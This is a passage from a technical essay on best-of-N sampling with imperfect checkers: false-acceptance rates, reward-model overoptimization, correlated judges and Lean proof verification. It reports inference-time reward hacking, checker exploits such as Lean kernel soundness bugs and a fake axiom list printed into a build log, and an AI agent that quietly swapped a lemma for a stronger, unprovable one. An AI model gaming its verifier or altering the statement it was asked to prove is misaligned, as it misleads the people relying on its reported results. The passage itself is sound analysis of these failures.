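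Dorner and colleagues prove a more general result. If a scorer's limit is below 100%, then for any number of samples n there are other scorers that perform almost identically up to n but whose success later goes to zero or to 100%. For example, suppose the model writes a particular kind of wrong answer once in a million draws and the scorer gives it the top score. Tests with 300 samples will almost never include that answer, but it will win nearly every batch of ten million. If a stricter threshold always improves precision, success cannot fall as N grows, but it can still stop rising at any point.

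The divergence also shows up at modest sample sizes. Dorner and colleagues had several language models score 1,000 answers by Qwen3-1.7B to one GSM8K question. Best-of-N worked almost equally well with all the judges up to three samples, then the results diverged. Over the whole test set, judges with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed the same with few samples, but a gap appeared as the number of samples grew.

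A trial with five or ten samples is weak evidence of whether a scorer will work with hundreds. Measuring f directly is better but takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that f is below 0.037%, the rate needed for a 90% ceiling at p = 1/300, one would have to run the checker on roughly 8,000 wrong answers to such a task without a single acceptance.

### Why a weak model may never catch up with a strong one

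If sampling is inexpensive, many attempts by a small model might substitute for one attempt by a large model. Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. Both have extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with many more tests. They used the original tests as the checker and the extended tests as the standard of correctness, so a false acceptance was a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones.

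They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. For Command Light, a weak model from Cohere, they collected 1,000 per HumanEval+ task because so few of its programs passed. They removed tasks on which the two sets of tests contradicted each other. They then calculated the share of each model's accepted programs that were correct, which is the accuracy the model would reach with unlimited samples.

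Weaker models had lower ceilings, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. For some of the weaker models, the ceiling was below the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model at the time. Such a model cannot match GPT-4o with these tests, even if its samples cost nothing. For other models the ceiling was higher, so the result doesn't rule out replacing a stronger model with repeated samples from a weaker one.

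Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. Fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct on 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks in this part of the analysis. On those tasks, the gap between weak and strong models was even larger.

Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simplified model to Llama 3.1 8B. The fitted model divides HumanEval+ into easy tasks, which Llama solves 87% of the time, and hard tasks, which Llama solves 13% of the time. With f at 25% for both, the success formula gives a ceiling of 96% on the easy tasks and 37% on the hard ones. The checker therefore limits accuracy most on the hard tasks, which are the ones repeated sampling is supposed to help with.

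These are old models and easy benchmarks, but the argument applies to any pair of models. A weak model cannot catch up if the strong model's single-attempt success rate is higher than the weak model's precision ceiling. That ceiling depends on the checker, and with no false acceptances it would be 100% on every task the weak model can solve at all. Stroebl and colleagues treated any program that passed the extended tests as correct. If some of those programs were wrong, the true ceilings are lower than they reported.

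### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

Iyengar analyzed the same HumanEval and MBPP programs and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. The false-positive rate of the original HumanEval tests rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between ability and false-positive rate was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP.

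Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is one minus precision, while Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which is f. Iyengar describes the result as a replication of theirs, which hides this difference. Both trends can hold at once. In an invented example that shows this, two models each give 1,000 answers, and the checker accepts every correct one.

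| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 900 | 100 |
| False-acceptance rate | 2% | 30% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 18 | 30 |
| Precision | 85% | 97% |

The stronger model's errors are 15 times as likely to pass, but it has 9 times as many correct answers and only a ninth as many wrong ones, so its precision is higher even though its f is much worse. The weaker model also fails to catch up in this example, because its ceiling of 85% is below the stronger model's single-attempt success rate of 90%.

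This reconciliation works only because the stronger model is usually right, but a task with a 90% success rate doesn't need hundreds of samples. On a task that each model solves 1% of the time, the same false-acceptance rates would give a ceiling of 34% for the weaker model and 3% for the stronger one. Iyengar's rates are averages over tasks and may not apply to the hardest ones, but they are a reason not to assume that a checker that worked for last year's model will work for this year's.

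A likely explanation is that weak models make crude mistakes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in *Variation in Verification*, where 15 language models judged each other's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B, so f rose from 32% to 83%. Weak models more often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors. Strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

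Zhou and colleagues found that t fell as problems got harder, but they found no consistent effect of difficulty on f. Judges often solved the problem themselves first and compared the answer with their own solution, so they rejected correct answers when that solution was wrong. On the hard problems, 39.1% of false rejections involved such a mistake. A learned judge's ceiling is therefore lower on hard problems because both p and t are lower.

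Selection can still narrow the gap between models when the problems are easier. On 181 mathematics problems that the models solved 70% to 80% of the time on average, filtering with GPT-4o cut Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. The smaller model made more mistakes, but GPT-4o caught more of them.

If a scorer gives a number, the user can partly undo the effect by moving the threshold. Iyengar used 19 reward models to compare the wrong answers of two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's errors passed more often with 16 of the 19 reward models. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the difference disappeared. A test suite has no threshold to adjust, so somebody has to write better tests.

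The errors used to measure f also have to come from the model that will write the answers, as *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues. The 2.0% rate for AceMath-7B-RM was measured on wrong answers that researchers made by corrupting correct ones, so it may well be too optimistic for a model's own errors.

### Checking the same answer several times

Checking each answer more than once can lower f, but how much depends on how independent the checks' errors are. If three checks each accept 10% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, only 0.1% of wrong answers pass all three. Rerunning the same test suite usually gives the same result. Language-model judges vary from one call to the next, but their errors are far from independent.

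Iyengar looked at eight judges' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. A third of those answers were accepted by at least six judges. Taking the majority of nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, raised f from 50.7% to 53.4% and t from 93.1% to 95.5%. f rose by the larger factor, so f/t got slightly worse, and the extra calls did not usefully improve the success rate. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, majority voting cut f by a quarter and raised t by 7%, which added 4.8 points to the success rate with 64 samples per question.

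Adding more judges does not necessarily add independent votes, either. According to *Checking the Checkers*, nine leading models acting as judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

Requiring every check to accept is stricter than taking a majority, but some wrong answers pass every time. If the same 5% of a model's wrong answers pass a judge on every call, more calls cannot reduce the false acceptance rate f below 5%. On a task where 1% of samples are correct, this limits the chance of selecting a correct answer to 17%.

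## What happens when a learned judge picks the highest score

With a reward model, users normally submit the answer with the highest score, so a larger batch raises the score an answer needs to win. Success then depends on the few answers the judge ranks at the very top, and these can be worse than the ones just below them. More samples can therefore lower the chance of success on a task, which cannot happen when a scorer only accepts or rejects.

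### Why the maximum finds a judge's largest errors

An invented example shows the effect. A model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and a judge's scores fall into three bands.

| Score | Share of all answers | Share of these that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.1% | 0% |
| Middle | 20% | 80% |
| Low | 79.9% | 5% |

This judge is fairly good. It ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one 87% of the time, counting ties as half. Its worst flaw concerns one answer in a thousand, which is wrong and gets the top score. The chance of success with the highest-scoring answer is:

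| Samples | 1 | 10 | 25 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 71% | 78% | 72% | 59% | 29% |

Iyengar gives the formula behind such figures. Let R(b) be the share of answers in band b or a lower band, and q(b) the share of answers in band b that are correct. With ties broken at random,

success = Σ [R(b)ᴺ − R(b−1)ᴺ] · q(b), summed over all bands

The term in square brackets is the probability that b is the highest band in the batch. The chance that a batch contains a top-band answer rises from 2.5% at N = 25 to 63% at N = 1,000. As N grows, the success rate approaches the precision of the top band, which is zero here. If the user instead used the same judge only to accept or reject answers, and submitted a random answer from the upper two bands, the success rate would level off at 80%.

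Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the item most. They state a theorem that under best-of-N, true quality either moves in one direction as N grows or has a single turning point. Their tuning method uses examples of known quality to look for that point and stops there.

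The theorem cannot hold for every judge. Suppose that in the example above, one answer in a hundred million scored even higher and was correct. Success would peak at 25 samples, fall to almost zero by 10,000, and eventually climb towards 100%. A single peak may still be a sensible assumption within the range of N that a user can test.

### A law for the rise and fall

Researchers often measure the strength of selection by how far it moves the submitted answers from the model's ordinary ones. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. For best-of-N it is

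KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

with natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. The formula follows from the answers' ranks. Suppose u is the fraction of the model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single random draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the highest-scoring of N draws, it has density N·uᴺ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density over the submitted answers gives the formula. Ties between scores can only make the divergence smaller, so the formula is also an upper bound.

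The divergence is 1.4 nats at N = 10, 3.6 at N = 100, 5.9 at N = 1,000 and 8.2 at N = 10,000. Selection therefore gets stronger slowly, by about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in samples.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how answer quality changes as N grows. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A smaller judge then picked the answer it scored highest out of N, and the gold model graded that answer.

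The gold score first rose with N and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, it followed

gain in gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the judge. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and then tested it successfully on a run with up to 60,000 samples. That makes it a real prediction and more than a curve drawn through known points.

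Under this law, the gain declines slowly after its peak. If the peak is at N = 100, ten samples give 86% of the maximum gain and 1,000 samples still give 92%. The gain would return to zero only at about five million samples. With such a judge, drawing hundreds of samples would do little harm, but most of them would be wasted.

Better judges had higher peaks. Judges of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and improved with more data beyond that. Selection helped less when a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the answers instead of a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the peak stayed at almost the same divergence.

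These scores measure degrees of quality, averaged over prompts. On a single task with right and wrong answers, the success rate can fall much more abruptly, as in the three-band example.

### How the best number of samples depends on the judge's error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the damage using the average size of the judge's errors. Let ε² be the judge's mean squared error on the model's ordinary answers, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Let C measure how rare good answers are. Apart from constants and logarithms, the shortfall compared with a source of good answers is at most

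C/N + √(N·ε²)

The first term is the loss from drawing too few samples, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss from the judge's errors. Selecting one answer from N can make a rare answer up to N times as likely to appear, so it can multiply the mean squared error by up to N.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best N as (2C/ε)^(2/3), which grows slowly as the judge's typical error ε shrinks. Reducing the error to a tenth increases the best N only 4.6-fold, and a hundredfold increase requires reducing the error to a thousandth.

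For tasks with right and wrong answers, the result connects directly to the success rate p. The natural comparison is a source that draws only from the model's correct answers. It produces each of them 1/p times as often as the model does, so C is 1/p. A second theorem by Huang and colleagues then gives a tighter bound, again apart from constants:

e^(−Np) + √(N·ε²)

The first term is roughly the chance that N samples contain no correct answer. If a judge gives a score of 1 to every correct answer and to a fraction f of the wrong ones, ε² is about f when p is small. At N = 3/p, where coverage reaches 95%, the second term is √(3f/p), so the bound is useful only if f is far below p, which accept/reject selection also requires.

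If the checker never errs, ε is zero and only e^(−Np) remains, so additional samples always help.

The bound is loose in many cases. With p = 1%, f = 0.01% and 300 samples, the second term is 17 percentage points, while the actual loss given by the accept/reject formula is under one point. But Huang and colleagues also construct problems where the loss grows in proportion to √N. They add that a user may be unable to tell where the decline starts, especially since it differs from prompt to prompt.

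### Why the tail of the error matters

An inaccurate judge doesn't always cause a decline. Gao and colleagues analyze a simple case in which the score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected share of a score advantage that reflects real quality is then

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If answer quality and the judge's noise have equal variances, on average half of any advantage in score is real. The top-scoring answer of 100 is then on average 1.8 standard deviations better than a random one, compared with 2.5 for a perfect judge. With 10,000 answers, the figures are 2.7 and 3.9. This kind of noise wastes part of the gain, but quality keeps rising with N. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed must therefore come from another kind of error.

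One candidate is heavy-tailed error, in which extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) again treats the score as quality plus independent error, and examines answers that score above a rising threshold. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error has a heavy tail and quality a much lighter one, expected quality returns to that of a random answer, because almost every very high score comes from an extreme error.

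*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the tails of the judge's errors by a number θ, which is 2 for normal errors, 1 for exponential ones and below 1 for heavy tails. The largest of N errors grows at most as (log N)^(1/θ). Going from 100 to 10,000 samples doubles log N, so this limit grows by a factor of about 1.4 when θ is 2 and by a factor of 4 when θ is 0.5. If quality has a normal distribution, it cannot keep up with errors that grow at the θ = 0.5 rate.

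Right and wrong answers allow a similar calculation. Suppose a judge adds a bonus of Δ to every correct answer's score and random error to all scores. As earlier, the limit for large N depends on the ratio t/f at very strict thresholds:

- With normal errors, the ratio grows without limit and success approaches 100%.
- With exponential errors of scale s, the ratio levels off at e^(Δ/s). For a bonus of 3s and a success rate of 1%, success levels off at 17%.
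- With heavy-tailed errors, the ratio falls back to 1 and success returns to that of a single random draw.

Independent errors of this kind never make best-of-N succeed less often than a single random answer. If it does worse, the judge must systematically score some wrong answers above correct ones.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models. They used Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked close to normally distributed. On random strings of tokens, one reward model's scores looked light-tailed and the evidence for the other was ambiguous. The best token sequence they found by searching directly for high scores got 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its probability under the language model was around e^(−1340), so sampling would practically never produce it. The scoring errors that matter for best-of-N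 are those on answers the model writes once in a hundred or a thousand tries.

Kwa and colleagues concede that real errors are probably not independent of quality, so a light tail alone is weak reassurance. Iyengar found that the tail matters even with 16 samples when predicting how often a software agent's highest-scoring patch would resolve an issue. The forecast was five points too high using the measured tails of the judge's scores, and seven points too low using normal tails.

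### Plateaus and declines in experiments

The selection methods that Brown and colleagues tried on Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to MATH problems hardly improved after 100 samples. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the best method's accuracy rose from 40.5% to 41.4%, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The share of problems where the method failed to pick an available correct answer therefore grew from 42% to 57%.

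Huang and colleagues found both gains and losses at a similar scale. They generated 20,000 answers per prompt and used four reward models to choose among 8,192. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a single answer from Phi-3-Mini, a small model from Microsoft. "Pessimistic" is a selection rule that favors high scores but doesn't always pick the highest-scoring answer.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic |
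|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% | +15.4% | +18.4% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% | +41.7% | +41.5% |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

With OASST, accuracy on GSM8K rose with N and then fell below that of a single answer. Independent noise cannot explain that fall. With the two largest reward models, choosing among 8,192 answers was much better than drawing one, but these figures don't show whether a smaller batch would have done better still.

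Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, compared batch sizes of up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. With OASST as the judge, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5%. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. With two small judges from the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 series, accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell, and these judges performed worse than OASST overall.

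A recent theory allows for a plateau where Gao and colleagues fitted a decline. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much quality any selection can gain from a judge trained on M comparisons. In their model, true quality has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the gain is at most

σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2m)))

where K is the KL divergence and m is the number of training comparisons relevant to the prompt. For small N, the divergence is the smaller quantity, and the limit rises with N. Since K is close to log N − 1, the limit stops rising once N is a small multiple of m. Beyond that point, the judge has no information left for selection to use.

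Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. For each judge, they recorded the highest gain at any N. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, these peaks followed √(log M) closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest judge. Log M fit that judge's peaks almost as well, at 0.990, but the square root's advantage was clearer for the larger judges. Over that range, 500 times as much data raises √(log M) by only 40%.

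The experiment does not show what happens after the peak, because the fit uses only the peaks. Performance could still decline beneath a flat upper limit, and Aouad and colleagues write that it "can plateau or degrade". Their theory does explain why drawing more samples requires training the judge on better data.

Picking the highest score can also work well with small batches. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar compared it with accepting any patch above a fixed score. With 2 to 16 attempts per issue, submitting the highest-scoring patch resolved more issues than any threshold tested, so the top scores were evidently still informative at that scale.

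### When judges make the same mistakes

Using several judges helps only if they disagree about wrong answers. In the MATH-500 data described earlier, a third of wrong answers fooled at least six of eight model judges. When most judges tend to accept a wrong answer, a majority vote can make it more likely to be accepted than it would be with a single judge.

Iyengar proves that voting lowers the precision ceiling exactly when it increases the false-acceptance rate by a larger factor than the true-acceptance rate. In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers each fool a judge on 75% of calls, and the rest on 5%. A single call accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a large vote accepts 60%, because it accepts every wrong answer that fools the judge on most calls. If the judge always accepts 90% of correct answers and never accepts the other 10%, the true-acceptance rate stays at 90% under voting.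 When 40% of sampled answers are correct, the ceiling therefore falls from 56% to 50%.

The result changes if single calls often reject correct answers at random. For example, if each call has a 60% chance of accepting any given correct answer, a large vote accepts nearly all correct answers. The ceiling then rises from 46% to 53%, even though the vote also accepts more wrong answers.

Real judges fit both patterns. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine lowered the ceiling for 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling stayed at about 72% and the measured success rate moved by no more than 0.3 points. On GPQA, nine calls raised the ceiling for 86% of the questions, and the average ceiling rose from 57% to 64%. The gain in measured success rate grew with the number of samples, from 1.2 points at N = 4 to 3.3 at N = 16 and 4.8 at N = 64.

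More judge calls also cost money that could pay for more answers. When a judge call cost as much as an answer, always making nine calls scored 1.7 points below the best split of the budget on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below it on GPQA. Making only one call scored 0.1 and 2.6 points below the best split. Extra calls therefore barely helped on MATH-500 but were worth the money on GPQA, though nine was too many on both.

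### Methods that let learned judges use more samples

Huang and colleagues found that best-of-N can fall short of what is achievable when performance is measured by expected quality. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) defends best-of-N using a different measure, the win rate, which is the probability that the submitted answer beats a random answer from the same model. Win rate suits conversation or creative writing, where people can compare two texts but have no natural numerical scale for quality. Sriraman and Block prove that if N is well chosen, no other way of using the same judge can do better on this measure by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case.

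The two results are consistent. On tasks with right and wrong answers, win rate and expected quality are effectively the same, and Huang and colleagues also find that a well-tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal on those tasks.

"Optimal" here is relative to the judge, and the best N may be small. Let ε now be the probability that the judge misranks two ordinary answers. The loss from its errors is at most about N·ε·log(1/ε), a bound that still grows with N. Ignoring constants, keeping the bound below ten percentage points at N = 100 requires an ε of about one in 9,000. Large batches also add little to win rate. Even with a perfect judge and no ties, the win rate is N/(N + 1), which is 91% with ten samples and 99% with 100.

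Sriraman and Block also propose a change that prevents the decline. The user draws N answers, keeps the N/M with the highest scores, and submits one of these at random. The loss bound then contains M in place of N, plus a term of 1/N that shrinks as N grows. With the three-band judge, M = 5 and 1,000 samples, this rule would succeed about 78% of the time, compared with 29% for picking the highest score. The guarantee holds for any N, but the selection is only about as strong as best-of-M, so drawing hundreds of answers becomes safe but not much more useful. The user still has to choose M.

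The pessimistic rule from Huang and colleagues takes a similar approach. It computes a cutoff from the batch and accepts an answer with a probability that rises in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. A setting separate from the number of samples controls how cautious the rule is. Its guaranteed minimum performance does not fall as N grows. In tests with OASST on GSM8K, accuracy kept rising with N up to 8,192, but ended only 0.9% above that of a single answer. With better reward models, the rule was sometimes slightly worse than plain best-of-N, and many differences were within the margin of error.

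Yu and colleagues apply pessimism to each answer's score, lowering it more for answers unlike those on which the reward model is likely to be reliable. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, and the method subtracts a multiple of its error from the score.

The penalty helped a lot on GSM8K, where accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 samples, almost ten points above the plain reward model. Yu and colleagues say accuracy improves consistently as N grows, but in their figures it falls slightly after the peak. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy with the penalty dropped from 18.5% to 11.0%, still well above the 1.7% that the plain reward model fell to.

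Ignoring the reward model worked even better there. When Yu and colleagues used only the penalty, which favors the most ordinary-looking answer, accuracy peaked at 22.9% and was 22.1% with 512 samples. On MATH-500, the penalty alone also beat the penalty and reward model combined, by 11.9% to 10.1%. Much of the benefit on these two benchmarks therefore came from avoiding answers that a poor judge scored highly. The results don't show how much the penalty would add to a strong judge.

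Weaver instead combines many judges into one score, weighting them rather than counting votes. Iyengar tested its combined scores on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest combined score was 86% to 93% accurate with 4 to 64 samples, compared with about 81% for selection by the eight model judges. On GPQA, it was only about 43% accurate, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call. The MATH-500 test stopped at 64 samples, so it doesn't show whether the combined score would keep improving with hundreds.

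## What proof checkers, compilers and speed measurements certify

A checker's usefulness depends on what it checks. Proof checkers and compilers both make very few mistakes, but a checked proof can show that a whole task has been solved, while successful compilation shows little about whether a program works. Timing a program also gives a score without human or model judgment, but the score contains random error.

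### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. Each statement is a type, like "integer" or "list of numbers" in ordinary programming, and a proof is an expression of that type. People and models usually write proofs with tactics, which are commands that build parts of the expression. Tactics are complicated and can have bugs, but a much smaller program, the kernel, checks the finished expression and normally rejects the proof if a tactic produced a faulty step. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery for building and checking expressions in Lean's logic.

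For the formal statement, the false-acceptance rate f is therefore close to zero, and the precision ceiling is close to 100% on any problem the model can solve. Proofs in ordinary prose are much harder to check. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind project that graded 200 AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and found only 6.5% "meaningfully correct". Several independent AI reviews of *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) overlooked gaps in two of its arguments, which were found when GPT-5.6 Sol translated the paper into Lean.

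Lean's strictness lowers the true-acceptance rate. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) points out that a model may find a correct argument but fail to formalize it, for example because Lean's shared library, Mathlib, lacks a result the argument relies on. Such failures increase the number of samples needed but don't lead the user to submit a wrong proof.

### From thousands of short proofs to single long runs

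Earlier provers were specialized models that wrote a complete proof in one go, and researchers sampled them thousands of times per problem. The table shows results that *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports for miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems in Lean.

| Prover | Parameters | Solved with 32 samples | Solved with the largest N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 7 billion | 57.6% | 62.7% (N = 3,200) |
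| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 671 billion | 82.4% | 88.9% (N = 8,192) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32 billion | 88.1% | 92.2% (N = 8,192) |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 32 billion | 89.8% | 93.0% (N = 2,048) |

Extra samples helped more on PutnamBench, which contains 672 problems from an undergraduate competition. Pythagoras-Prover solved 48 of them with 32 samples per problem, 88 with 1,024 and 93 with 2,048.

General models working in long sessions have since overtaken these provers. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, and that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) then used GPT-5.5 to solve 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems, with one run per problem. They describe those 670 as all the solvable ones. With GPT-5.6 Sol, their system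 also solved 90 of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam.

In h1, the model edits a Lean file, gets error messages after each edit and eventually submits the file to a separate validator. If the validator rejects it, the model continues from the current file with a summary of what it has tried. A run therefore counts as one sample but can include many submissions. Successful runs took up to 1,123 rounds of rejection and revision. The N·f bound on the loss from false acceptances still applies if N counts submissions, even though they are not independent, so a reliable checker matters as much for a long run as for a large batch.

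Whether one long run is better than many short ones seems to depend on the model. On five open Erdős problems, a single h1 run did better than three attempts by the basic agent of Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, at a lower average cost per success. With much smaller models, Leang and colleagues found that starting over worked slightly better. Using a similar estimated amount of computation, Pythagoras-Prover solved 88 PutnamBench problems with 1,024 fresh attempts, while Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 by repeatedly correcting its proofs. Leang and colleagues suggest that a model correcting its own proof often keeps an early mistake.

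A proof checker can't help if the model never finds a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models a budget of up to $300 for each of 68 open Erdős conjectures. GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of them, and the other models resolved none. Moalla and colleagues settled eight of 236 research targets listed as open.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

Lean's kernel checks a proof against the formal statement, which may not express the problem the user had in mind. Some mismatches come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and division by zero also gives 0. Other mismatches occur when the formal statement omits a condition or part of the question.

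Such errors are common. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of miniF2F's formal statements. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 formal statements, about 60% of them research-level problems, and reports 291 corrected mismatches.

If an error in a formal statement makes it false, no correct proof exists, so the chance of success is zero for any N. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) repaired 20 such statements. Two provers had solved none of the originals. After the repairs, one solved three and the other solved two. If the error instead makes the statement too easy, drawing more samples makes an accepted proof more likely but doesn't bring the user closer to the intended result.

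Ammanamanchi and colleagues give Erdős Problem 124 as an example. The AI system Aristotle proved a weaker version than Erdős intended, and nobody noticed the mismatch until the proof turned out to be trivial. *Formal Conjectures* mentions a different flaw, an unintended extra assumption, which the proof didn't use. Sometimes the original question is unclear, as with Problem 728, where the first AI proof settled one reading. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), forum participants had to work out which version was meant before GPT-5.2 Pro extended the argument to it.

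A model that can edit the statement it is trying to prove can introduce new errors. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that could not prove one lemma while formalizing a proof of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture. The agent replaced the lemma with a stronger version that was unprovable, and a mathematician caught the change in review. People later found three similar errors in the project.

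The main safeguard is to fix the statement before the search starts and have an expert read it. One reading then covers every sample, however large N is. In 2026, formal proofs confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture using a statement that was already in the *Formal Conjectures* collection. The collection's maintainers also prove simple facts about new definitions and run automated provers on the statements, since an unexpectedly short proof or disproof often exposes an error. Moalla and colleagues' system "disproved" the Poincaré conjecture, which was proved in the 2000s, because the formal version lacked a condition.

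Language models can help with the reading, but they raise many false alarms. In a test by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

### Added axioms and kernel bugs

Lean's editor can show a theorem as checked even if a lemma it relies on contains `sorry`, the placeholder for an unfinished proof, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on, which are the assumptions Lean accepts without proof. Lean treats `sorry` as an axiom, and a normal proof should need no more than the three standard ones. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), a check of this kind revealed that a theorem depended on an omitted proof.

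The list of axioms a proof depends on has to come from a trusted program. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) originally read this list from the build log, where a submitted file could print a fake one. The check accepted a proof of `False`, from which any statement follows. A separate program now reads the dependencies directly.

Bugs can also let invalid proofs through. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, the `apply?` tactic could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues traced at least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's claimed proofs to this bug. Leang and colleagues used Lean 4.9.0, so the bug could in principle have affected some of their results.

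Bugs in the kernel are more serious. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. It exploited a kernel bug. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a bug report, according to a *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, reposted on skybrian-links. In September, the release notes for *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, listed three more ways to prove `False`, which an OpenAI researcher had found with the company's internal models. All three require deliberately constructed input, so they hardly change f for a model making an honest attempt. They matter more if a model tries to exploit the checker. On a problem the model cannot solve, every accepted proof is wrong, however small f is.

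For untrusted proofs, the Lean documentation recommends a tool called Comparator. It works in four steps:

1. The user supplies a trusted copy of the statement and a list of permitted axioms.
2. Comparator compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox, where malicious code cannot alter the verdict.
3. It checks that the submission proves the identical statement, with the same definitions, and uses only permitted axioms.
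4. It runs the whole proof through a fresh copy of the kernel.

Comparator could not stop the Collatz exploit because it used the same faulty kernel. It can also run nanoda, an independently written kernel, as a second check. Nanoda did not have that bug, but according to the release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the Lean bug and a separate nanoda bug. One of the September flaws also affected both kernels. A second kernel therefore lowers f, but by less than it would if the two never failed on the same proof.

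### Compilers and type checkers

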